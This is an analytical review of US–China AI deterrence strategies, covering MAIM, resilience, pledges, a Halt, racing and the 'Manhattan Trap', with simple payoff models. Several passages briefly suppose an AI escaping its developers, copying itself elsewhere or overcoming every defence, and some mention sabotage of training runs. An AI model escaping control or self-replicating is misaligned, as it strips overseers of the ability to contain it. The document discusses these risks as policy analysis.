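**Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Mazarr suggests that the United States make this a published doctrine and be open about its military posture. The two countries could also work together against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Mazarr adds that the United States should use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that others do not expect it to subjugate them. This restraint may matter more than the promise, which does little to reduce the motive for a preventive attack.

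Under MAIM, a government gathers intelligence mainly to know when to strike. Mazarr instead wants intelligence to keep governments from panicking over progress they have misjudged. He thinks information about AI programmes will become more important than information about foreign armed forces. Analysts would look for signs of misuse or loss of control, work out who was behind an attack, and track which AI abilities were advancing fastest.

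Mazarr wants the United States to keep investing in AI models and in its society's ability to use them, because a state that never falls far behind in AI has little reason to attack in desperation. He thinks the country is very unlikely to fall decisively behind. But the strategy also needs China to feel secure, and an American lead could alarm Beijing.

If two states each want a small margin of safety over the other, they cannot both have it. A game-theoretic model from RAND suggests that incentives will keep favouring faster development until states create ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the global risks. Mazarr's third element may therefore turn into the race it is meant to calm unless the two countries also agree on a pace, and he does not propose such an agreement.

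**Resilience** is the centrepiece of Mazarr's proposal. He wants to protect the AI industry by hiding, dispersing and defending its facilities and keeping spare capacity. He also wants a society-wide programme of much better cybersecurity, training for the population, and plans for keeping essential services going when their systems are damaged. He includes work on AI alignment and control, which would make domestic AI accidents less likely.

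Resilience should make an attack less rewarding. As a substitute for the secure second strike, Mazarr wants to add a risk of retaliation by a wide range of means, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished. The retaliating state's own use of AI may weaken this deterrent. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, examines attacks that disrupt or manipulate AI in military systems and critical infrastructure, and notes that governance proposals rarely address them. If commanders come to rely on AI to identify an attacker or choose a response, an enemy might prevent retaliation by corrupting that AI.

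Resilience could also weaken the preventive motive by making second place less frightening. RAND research argues that, in plausible middling scenarios, even a modest advantage in resilience and risk management could let a country that loses the race to advanced AI pull ahead later. A RAND podcast (2026) presents Mazarr's similar view that the countries best able to handle AI's social shocks may do best. A government that believed this would have less reason to treat its rival's breakthrough as a final defeat. But a government that expects the winner to disarm everyone else would be hard to convince.

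### AGI Rideout

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, offer a narrower strategy for the United States, inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. The strategy's name echoes a phrase from nuclear planning, where a force "rides out" an attack if enough of it survives to respond. After 1960 the United States came to rely less on exposed bombers and more on missiles in submarines and concrete silos, so it no longer had to launch quickly to be able to launch at all.

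They want to make the American AI ecosystem more resilient, which would help deter attacks and keep technological progress going if one came. They also want the United States to develop ways to counter new military capabilities that rivals gain from AI, which would make it harder for a rival to exploit a new weapon before the United States could respond.

Because Frelinger and Mueller do not aim to win the race to AGI or restrict the pace of progress, Rideout does not require a treaty with China, inspections of Chinese laboratories, or sabotage to slow their work. The United States could begin Rideout alone, whereas Resilient Equilibrium works fully only if China also makes and keeps a pledge.

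Proponents of restraint and resilience argue that the United States should prioritise avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes. If AGI arrives suddenly in China, the protections already in place will limit what China can do with its lead. If progress is slow, the same protections will still help against hackers and against weapons that improve a little each year. If AGI never arrives, the country will only have spent more on security than it needed to. Racing, by contrast, depends on winning, and MAIM depends on recognising a dangerous project in time.

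This is a good argument for starting on Rideout under any forecast, but it gives less reason to expect that Rideout would always work. New defences take time to design and build, so if a rival compressed a decade of AI research into a year, its weapons might stay ahead of American countermeasures. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that conquering a nuclear state with well-prepared forces would remain extremely difficult even for a country with AGI, which suggests that the United States could survive such a gap.

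### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues is about how a state can keep others from attacking its AI development. He observes that a race can lead to war only if a government acquires a motive to attack and then decides that attacking is a good idea. Much of the debate concerns the motive, but Mueller concentrates on the decision, which depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can really do. He also warns against assuming that China would want to attack, since its leaders might be content to let the Americans build AGI first and then to steal the research and put the technology to better use.

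**Denial** here means that a state protects itself by intercepting attacks, concealing or hardening its facilities, and keeping spare capacity, including in allied countries. Mueller points out that the state pays most of the cost in advance, whether or not anyone attacks, and that companies may resist security measures that slow them down. Gaps in the protection matter a great deal because an attacker can pick the weakest point, which might be a chip factory, a power line or a senior researcher. Mueller calls this approach "protect and preempt", since a state can also protect itself by destroying its rival's means of attack. He notes that this could start a major war. Mazarr's pledge would presumably also forbid much of it.

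**Punishment** may be cheaper for the United States, which already pays for armed forces able to fight China. But threatening to destroy the attacker's AI industry in retaliation may not be enough. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its weaker AI sector to destroy its rival's stronger one. The threatened punishment must then extend beyond AI, which makes it less credible. A nuclear arsenal may deter a missile campaign against data centres across the country, but hardly anyone would expect a nuclear response to one corrupted training run. Red lines can make a threat clearer, but they also let an opponent see how far it can safely go.

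**Reassurance** means making peace look better than attack. Leaders weigh an attack against the future they expect if they do nothing, and Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. A state that leads in AI could share some technology, let its companies work with the rival's, or be open about its plans. It could even leave its AI infrastructure exposed to assure the rival that it could retaliate. Reassurance requires a reputation that a government may not have and cannot build quickly, and rivals will believe actions more readily than words. Mueller thinks inducements work best when the benefits are continuous and depend on good behaviour. He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do, but admits that Washington has little influence over such claims compared with companies trying to attract investment.

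Covert attacks weaken denial, punishment and reassurance. Denial works poorly when an attacker loses almost nothing by trying, because even a tiny chance of success may be worth taking. Punishment fails if the victim does not know whom to punish. Reassurance is similarly weakened because a state could accept shared technology while secretly sabotaging its partner's training runs, and nobody would know to withdraw the benefits. However, Mueller writes that attacks small or subtle enough to hide may also do less damage.

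Denial and punishment can together deter an attack that neither would deter alone. Suppose an attacker values wrecking a training run at 100, spends 1 on a covert attempt, and has a 50 per cent chance of success. If protection cuts that chance to 2 per cent, the expected gain falls from 50 to 2, which is still more than the attacker spends. If the victim has no protection but threatens a penalty of 50, and has a 10 per cent chance of identifying the attacker, the attacker's expected loss rises only to 6, far below the expected gain of 50. With both measures, the attacker expects to gain 2 and lose 6, so it should leave the project alone.

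In this example, even a poor ability to identify attackers helps once the target is well protected. Mueller considers better attribution desirable without reservation because, unlike many other measures, it does not conflict with the other ways of averting attack. Sharing technology, by contrast, may make a rival less hostile but more capable of attacking, and a rival may see forces strong enough to punish an attacker as preparations to attack.

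### Would anyone believe the pledge?

Mazarr's pledge has a discouraging precedent. In 1982 the Soviet Union promised never to use nuclear weapons first. NATO governments gave the promise little weight, and Russia dropped it in 1993. A promise not to sabotage AI projects would be harder to trust, because a state could break it secretly.

Mazarr concedes that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem. He wants the pledge to be a baseline for other confidence-building measures, and he relies on resilience to make each side depend less on the other's promises.

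The earlier game between two AI powers shows how this could work. A state that scored mutual waiting at −4 struck whatever its rival did, because striking alone scored −3. If the rival becomes so resilient that striking alone scores −6, and the other payoffs stay the same, then striking scores −6 whatever the rival does. Waiting scores −4(1 − p) − 10p = −4 − 6p, where p is the chance that the rival strikes, so waiting is better as long as p is below one third.

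Resilience removes the preventive motive in this case but leaves some reason for preemption, since the state still loses heavily if it waits and the rival attacks. A pledge could now be useful, because it only has to persuade the state that an attack is unlikely. It is also easier to believe, at least if both states have become resilient, because each is promising not to launch an attack that would gain it nothing. The most dangerous time would be before the protections were finished, when an attack could still succeed and there was little reason to believe the pledge.

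Mazarr's demand for better intelligence creates another difficulty. A hacker who can read the records of a rival's training run is often well placed to corrupt them. If China found American spies in a laboratory's network, it could not easily tell whether they were there to watch or to sabotage. Mazarr does not explain how a government could get the intelligence he wants without gaining access that would make its pledge look insincere.

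The pledge would also have to hold during a real scare. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe an exercise about how the American government should respond to the development of AGI. Participants who thought that AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. An aggressive response need not be an attack, but officials who are ready to bypass procedures in an emergency might also set aside a doctrine that they or their predecessors adopted in calmer times.

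### A rival's uncontrolled AI

Suppose American intelligence learns that a Chinese laboratory is about to begin an intelligence recursion, and that the laboratory's own engineers doubt they can control it. A government that followed MAIM would try to disable the project. One that had promised not to interfere could warn Beijing and share its evidence. Both would be easier if the two countries were already cooperating on common dangers, as Mazarr proposes. If Beijing went ahead anyway, Washington would have to prepare for the consequences.

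*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in RAND exercises wanted three preparations made before a crisis began: the ability to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks quickly, more resilient critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan. These would help whether the AI had escaped from a Chinese or an American laboratory, and even if it had already copied itself elsewhere, when bombing the laboratory would achieve little.

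Resilience is a reasonable answer to an AI that disrupts banks or power stations, because a prepared society can contain the damage and recover, but it would not protect against a superintelligence that could overcome every defence and leave no chance of recovery. Mazarr thinks such a sudden and complete danger is unlikely, and he includes AI alignment and control among the defences he recommends. But American work on alignment can make a Chinese system safe only if the Chinese laboratory uses it. Mazarr also does not say what a state should do if the unlikely case occurs.

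The pledge could include an exception allowing a state to stop an AI project that threatened everyone. The two governments would have to agree in advance on what evidence would justify using it, because any state that wanted to cripple its rival could claim to be preventing a catastrophe.

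## The case that sabotage threats would not deter, and that limits must be agreed

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues think threats of sabotage would be dangerous. Other critics think the threats would fail, because a government that badly wanted superintelligence would accept the risk of being sabotaged. Some of these critics want governments to agree on limits to AI development instead, and to use force only against states that break the agreement.

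### A threat that costs only the project

Rehman and colleagues objected that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having a rival wreck it. Suppose a government values reaching superintelligence first at 100 and thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of finishing undisturbed. Halting is worth 0, and so is being sabotaged if the government loses only its project. Racing therefore has an expected value of 20, and the government loses nothing by trying.

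Now suppose that a racer who is maimed loses an amount, c, in addition to the project. Racing has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 − 0.8c, which is positive when c is below 25. The threat therefore deters only if the racer would lose more than a quarter of the prize's value on top of the project.

Wasted investment could supply part of this extra cost. If finishing the project would take another 10 in spending, a government that halts keeps that money, and the further loss needed to deter it drops to 12.5. Money already spent on research adds nothing, because it is gone whatever the government decides. A government that halts can still use its data centres for ordinary services, so threatening to destroy them does add a cost, but it is also the threat most likely to start a war.

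David Abecassis (2025) accepts part of this reply in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. The essay is part of a series that presents only its named authors' views. He thinks cautious leaders might refuse to race if they were very likely to lose a huge investment or set off a wider conflict, even if the average payoff favoured racing. But fear of a rival could also make them more reckless than usual. And they may never have to decide to race, because private companies do most of the work and a government afraid of falling behind can leave those companies alone.

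Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would stop a project at all. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and go back to an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have damaged. A worm aimed at AI chips would have to work on different makes of hardware run by different operators, who could cut the power once they noticed it. Abecassis has also watched two tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis. The players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other, which slowed both countries but stopped neither. He calls this a limited sample, and such results depend heavily on what the designers assume sabotage can do.

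If sabotage only delays a project, the racer can try again. Three attempts with a 20 per cent chance each give it about a 49 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Its odds might even improve, since *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that each side could run out of ways to attack as the other repaired its weaknesses. But a delay can still decide a race. A country that leads by six months and loses a year to sabotage falls behind, unless it has delayed its rival by as much.

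### Stronger threats are harder to believe

If losing the project would not deter a racer, its rival can threaten to attack something else as well. Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably have to rely on such threats, which would turn it from a policy of denial into a more dangerous policy of punishment. The racer may also doubt that the punishment would come. If it thinks there is only a one in four chance that a rival who sabotaged its project would go on to wider attacks, those attacks would have to inflict a loss of 100, as much as the whole prize, to add the expected loss of 25.

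Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question whether the rival would attack even once. Their main objection is that the victim can deter the saboteur. In their example, the United States leads in AI and China is considering an attack. They read the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as saying that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on an American data centre would, in their view, be even riskier. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination, which may never come, to an immediate risk of nuclear war.

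Rivals may also have a safer way to keep up, which is to steal the leading model. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal one from the United States if it tried. But China might lack the chips to compete even with the same model, as Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence).

Current norms also weaken the threat. Governments treat AI training as normal and missile attacks on data centres as an outrage. Wildeford and Delaney think deterrence would require governments to see a large training run as close to an act of war. American leaders who did not see it that way could dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

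These arguments are much stronger against missiles than against hacking, which Delaney says is already normal between states. A threat to corrupt a training run is therefore believable, but the damage may be too small to deter the racer. Destroying its power stations might do enough damage, but that threat is hard to believe. MAIM's escalation ladder is meant to solve this by letting a state prove its resolve with small attacks first. That works if the racer takes the small attacks as a sign of worse to come, but it may conclude that they are the most its rival dares to do.

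Delaney weighs arguments on both sides and estimates about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as a prediction, by which he means that AI is slowed by six months or more. He gets this figure by multiplying three estimates. He sees about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he sees a 60 per cent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If both happened, he sees a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

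That figure is too low for a delay alone. Delaney's second step already includes six months of delay, so the chance of a delay after his first two steps is 42 per cent, whether or not the United States backs down. The 25 per cent is better understood as the chance that the United States gives up the race. All three numbers are personal judgements, but they show how someone can think each step more likely than not and still expect MAIM to fail.

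Delaney gives a reason for American restraint that also answers Rehman and colleagues. If China feared superintelligence enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for American ones. The United States would then gain Chinese limits by halting, which it could not gain by having its AI projects sabotaged.

### What an agreement adds

A government that halts alone gives up the prize, and its rival may win it, but under an agreement the rival halts too. Suppose the government values a joint halt at 30 instead of 0, with the other original numbers unchanged. Racing has an expected value of 20, so it is no longer worthwhile, even if the government would lose only the project to sabotage.

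The agreement also creates an opportunity to cheat. A state that hid its project while its rival made no progress might have a 40 per cent chance of finishing. Cheating would then be worth 40, and complying 30. Inspections could remove the incentive to cheat by cutting the chance of success below 30 per cent. If they could not, a penalty of about 17 for a cheat who failed would be enough to remove it. In this example, an agreement therefore needs some punishment, but less than MAIM does.

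It also matters which activities the agreement forbids. Abecassis lists seven conditions for deterrence to succeed, three of which concern the red line. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and its rivals must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The threatening side also needs the ability and the will to act. The threatened loss must outweigh what the other side could gain, and the other side's leaders must respond to incentives.

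Abecassis thinks MAIM is weakest on the red line. Hendrycks suggests an intelligence recursion as the line, but Abecassis considers this about as late as anyone could react. He would move the line earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. If rivals stopped a state at this stage, it would be much further from the prize. If its chance of finishing were 5 per cent instead of 20, an extra loss of just over 5 would deter it. However, everyone would wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI. No government is likely to accept that delay because a rival demands it while the rival keeps building, which is a strong reason to negotiate the line.

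*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, describes what countries would need to build. Its "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for stopping dangerous AI work on demand. Its "Halt" is a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI until researchers have good reason to think they can continue safely, which could take decades. Barnett and Scher don't think governments would agree to a Halt today, so they want the Off Switch to be ready by the time governments might agree.

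They rate the risk of war as high under a "Threat of Sabotage" regime and low under a Halt, and the risk of losing control of AI as medium under the first and low under the second. Under both, they rate the risk that malicious people misuse AI as low and the risk of a lasting authoritarian or otherwise harmful order as medium. The ratings for loss of control differ partly because states might stop fearing each other and still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons. Threats meant to preserve the balance of power would not address that danger.

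This comparison is somewhat generous to the Halt because it covers the risks of a Halt that is already established and lists the difficulty of establishing one as a separate drawback. A major power that refused to join, or a country that cheated and refused to stop, could bring back much of the danger of war.

The two regimes could also grow more alike, because a sabotage regime with shared monitoring and fewer chips would be close to an Off Switch. Barnett and Scher say that a sabotage regime is stable only if each country can detect and stop a secret project within the other's "breakout time", the time it would take to exceed the permitted level of AI. They also ask what a palatable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would be. Countries could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres and chip factories, as the naval powers scrapped warships under the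 Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

### Cooperation backed by deterrence

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum take a middle view in *Against racing to AGI*. They start from the common belief that competition over AI is a prisoner's dilemma. They then change the payoffs because, they argue, the winner of a race might lose control of its AI or might never dominate anyone, and cooperation would bring its own benefits.

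| Outcome for one state | Payoff if AI is a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in *Against racing to AGI* |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 5 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

With the first set of payoffs, a state should race whatever its rival does, but with the second it should race only if it thinks its rival is fairly likely to race. If r is the chance that the rival races, the expected value is 5(1 − r) for refraining and 3(1 − r) + r for racing, so refraining is better as long as r is below two thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so the exact threshold means little. The more useful result is that a state needs some confidence, but not certainty, that its rival will refrain.

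This result depends on the benefits of cooperation. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the same as racing alone, any chance that the rival was racing would make racing the better choice.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence and cooperation might work well together. Deterrence could give researchers more time to make AI safe, and cooperation could help them achieve more in that time. But threats against large data centres would not stop people from finding better algorithms or designing better chips, which might eventually let a dangerous project do without such a data centre. Threats could also create so much hostility that cooperation became impossible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that states should pursue cooperation with determination, and leave open whether states should pursue deterrence.

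### Agreements without force behind them

Supporters of MAIM reply that states will break any agreement that has no force behind it. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which provided for no routine inspections, then ran a huge secret weapons programme. An analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, draws a similar lesson for AI from Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and from Soviet nuclear arms control. It argues that China is behind in AI models and hardware and would gain by slowing everyone else down while trying to speed up.

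An agreement that really stopped both countries would preserve the American lead, so this objection is mainly a prediction that China would cheat. NIPP also objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, unlike the weapons that arms controllers usually count and cap. But NIPP describes the contest as one over industrial inputs. Some of those can be counted, so Abecassis's proposal to limit chips and data centres avoids part of the problem.

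Many who want an agreement also want it backed by force. Abecassis begins his essay with a 2023 *TIME* article in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

The two camps therefore disagree less about whether to use force than about whether threats or inspections should come first. Hendrycks and Khoja expect MAIM's threat of sabotage to push states into accepting inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish violations it cannot detect, and it would need the inspections to detect them. The state could avoid this problem by threatening targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but Abecassis compares this to blackmail and thinks it would be unprecedented.

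An agreement makes some penalties easier to impose. A state that broke the agreement could hardly claim to be doing lawful research, and other members would have more reason to join in sanctions or cut off its supply of chips. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that there are few concrete proposals for penalties strong enough to keep major powers from cheating. A treaty also would not make it safer to bomb a nuclear power's data centre, so Wildeford and Delaney's doubts about who would dare to strike apply to the enforcers of a Halt as well.

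### Calls for a slower pace in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. A company can admit evaluators on its own, but it cannot set a common pace unless its competitors agree, including those in China.

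Later that month, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments say the talks are for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to accounts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the talks are only about superintelligence in the usual sense.

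On 10 November, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in command of them, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident channel could be useful if an AI escaped its developers, or if one government mistook an accident for an attack. But neither government mentioned inspections, penalties, or limits on what the two countries may build in its announcement. When Trump agreed to the channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

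## The case for racing ahead without mutual limits

Trump's reluctance to accept guardrails reflects a common view in Washington that the United States is safer ahead of China than in an agreement with it. Some opponents of mutual limits trust in a long American lead, and others distrust treaties. The political scientist Sarah Kreps wants speed because she thinks slow progress would itself be dangerous.

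### Security through a lead

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that countries with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it. He wanted the United States to compete fiercely to get it first. He argued that a "healthy lead" would make AI safer, because the leading country could give up part of its lead to spend more time on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The United States could then, he wrote, set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Dario Amodei, who called for a slower pace in 2026, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

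Racing ahead requires no trust in China and no inspections. The United States would not need to know whether a secret Chinese laboratory was breaking the rules, so long as its own laboratories were further along. The United States also starts with far more money and chips. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion that year, while Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion over three years. He added that this advantage would be decisive only if everything depended on computing power and the race to AGI.

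Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it unclear how Aschenbrenner's plan would work. China would have to let the United States finish, and then either give in to intimidation or lose a conflict without doing more damage than Americans would accept. The American government would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. An American monopoly on superintelligence might also help a would-be dictator at home.

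### Limits that only one side keeps

A state that distrusts treaties can prefer racing even if it doubts its lead will last. In their NIPP analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that American law would make American companies obey an agreement, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They doubt that inspectors could correct this, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector would find nothing different to count. They want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud computing, and otherwise to develop AI as fast as possible.

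The harm from a one-sided limit depends on how much the other side can cheat. Suppose the United States and China normally progress at the same pace, the United States is a year ahead, and an agreement halves the pace of any country that complies. If only the United States complies and China continues at its normal pace, the American lead disappears in two years. If China cheats moderately and works at three quarters of its normal pace, the lead lasts four years. If both comply, China needs two years instead of one to reach today's American level. Dodge and Hochberg's argument is therefore strongest against an agreement that cannot catch even blatant cheating.

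Dodge and Hochberg offer some evidence that mutual limits would be poorly enforced. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services. But the export controls that Dodge and Hochberg prefer also require the United States to track chips, and to do so without Chinese help. Those controls can slow China down even if some chips get through, though inspectors inside Chinese data centres would probably see more than customs officers outside the country.

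Experts disagree about what inspectors could learn. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and that verification has worked under such conditions before. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to see a state's military and commercial secrets.

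### A shorter period of uncertainty

In her own chapter, Kreps argues for speed, but not for secrecy or dominance. She thinks the most dangerous time is the years before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She reasons from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten others. The dilemma is worse when nobody can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Governments could at least count missiles, but much AI progress is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters.

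Kreps expects AGI to reduce misunderstanding. Before ordering a blockade, for example, a government could use AGI to simulate how the other side would interpret it. If several governments used compatible simulations, their forecasts might partly converge even if their aims differed.

Racing to shorten a dangerous period reduces the total risk only if it does not make each year much more dangerous. If the chance of war over AI is 2 per cent a year, the total risk over 15 years is about 26 per cent. Cutting the period to five years at the same annual risk lowers the total to about 10 per cent. But if racing raises the annual risk to 6 per cent, the total over those five years is about 27 per cent.

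Kreps's historical example also gives mixed support. She cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the superpowers were deeply uncertain about each other. But the atomic bomb arrived at the start of that period and did not end the uncertainty. The arrival of AGI may do even less to reduce uncertainty. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, warns in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that AGI might emerge gradually and without anyone being able to observe it.

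Kreps also assumes that governments and leading companies can follow each other's progress, for instance through published test results and estimates of computing power. She admits that a state that opens up may lose out to one that does not, and that China might choose secrecy. Her argument therefore supports fast development that rivals can watch rather than a secret race, and letting rivals watch already requires some mutual restraint.

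She estimates that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, little of the ambiguous period is left to shorten.

### What the two governments say

The American government talks openly about winning the AI race. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. That July the White House published an AI action plan called *Winning the Race*. In September 2026, as Rendall and colleagues report, Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A congressional commission had gone further in 2024, recommending a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

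American policy has been less consistent than this language. Dodge and Hochberg complain that the action plan neglects geopolitics and mentions China only twice, and that the National Security Strategy of November 2025 focuses on China's economic challenge. The administration has also let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It would be unlikely to let its main rival buy hardware for building superintelligence if it expected the first superintelligence to dominate everyone else.

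China officially favors cooperation. Days after the American plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg see this as an attempt to write the rules and slow down the country in the lead. The Chinese plan does not show what Chinese laboratories are trying to build. Stokes thinks AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but is not the guiding goal for the Chinese AI community that it is for Silicon Valley.

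Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. If he is right, American talk of winning could push China into a race it had not planned to join, because its government might decide that staying out was too risky.

### Racing with a strike in reserve

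Advocates of racing seldom discuss what the United States should do if it is about to lose. Stokes does. He assumes that AGI has arrived or is imminent, without predicting whether it will come, and asks what the two governments would have to decide.

In the CNAS report, Stokes recommends that American officials hold an exercise to work out when and how they might try to keep China from reaching AGI. He also wants the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. His less dramatic recommendations include tracking the inputs to AGI, keeping American technology from helping China's AI development, and talking to China about AGI.

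Stokes's passages on force received the most attention. TechRadar quoted them under the headline *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, which makes them sound like a simple call for bombing. Stokes writes that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls an attack with missiles and bombs the "final option" and says it would carry the greatest risk of escalation. Describing that option and proposing an exercise is not recommending that the United States bomb China, though an exercise could make an attack easier to carry out.

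Stokes also warns that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would first have to find useful and affordable ways to apply it. If that took years, the other side would have time to catch up. His analysis therefore supports stealing AGI more than bombing the country that built it.

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times responded with a furious commentary. It called talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and pointed to CNAS's long history of advising the American government. It acknowledged that Stokes had warned about escalation, but expressed fear that his ideas could become official policy. The commentary suggests that Chinese officials could take an American planning exercise for a threat, although it is not a government statement.

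TechRadar asks whether China would be equally justified in bombing American data centres to protect itself. The question is awkward for anyone who wants to race while keeping the option to attack a rival. If a state may attack when its rival is about to reach AGI first, and the United States is ahead, China may be the first country with grounds to attack. MAIM at least applies the same rule to both countries, whereas a government that pursues AGI while threatening to stop its rival is asking for an exemption that the rival has no reason to grant.

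### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the beliefs that motivate a race also give rivals a reason to attack. An advocate of racing must believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. But a rational Chinese government that understood this would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence.

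They find only three ways for a racing state to avoid a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand how important superintelligence is, which contradicts the case for racing. It might keep the project secret, which is probably impossible at the necessary scale. Or its rivals might believe they could win, but then the racing state cannot be confident of winning.

The last possibility creates a problem for Aschenbrenner's healthy lead. Suppose a rival values winning the race at 5, losing it at −10, and a war that stops both projects at −6. It prefers racing to war only if its chance of winning is above about 27 per cent, so it does better to attack once the leader's chance rises past about 73 per cent. The leader therefore faces an attack just as its lead becomes large enough to give it time for safety work.

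Nuclear retaliation could make a larger lead safe. If it lowers the score for war to −9, the rival keeps racing so long as its chance of winning is above about 7 per cent. Katzke and Futerman reply that a rival might hope to keep the conflict small by using hackers or conventional weapons. Their argument depends heavily on whether it could, because a rival that expected nuclear war might accept a serious risk of losing the race.

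Like Wildeford and Delaney, Rendall and colleagues doubt that a government would attack a nuclear power over an apparently harmless research project. They think war would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, or if a race worsened a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

The trap does not apply to every country that wants to stay ahead. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. If AI improves military power only gradually, rivals can keep up through their own programmes and have less reason to attack. But coming first then matters less too, so there is less reason to reject limits for the sake of it.

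### What haste does to safety

Brundage thinks competition is already leading AI companies to cut corners. Writing in 2025, he says the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if others do. Outside testers often had days or weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that better testing methods explain some of the change, but points out that companies still released models with faults they could easily have found.

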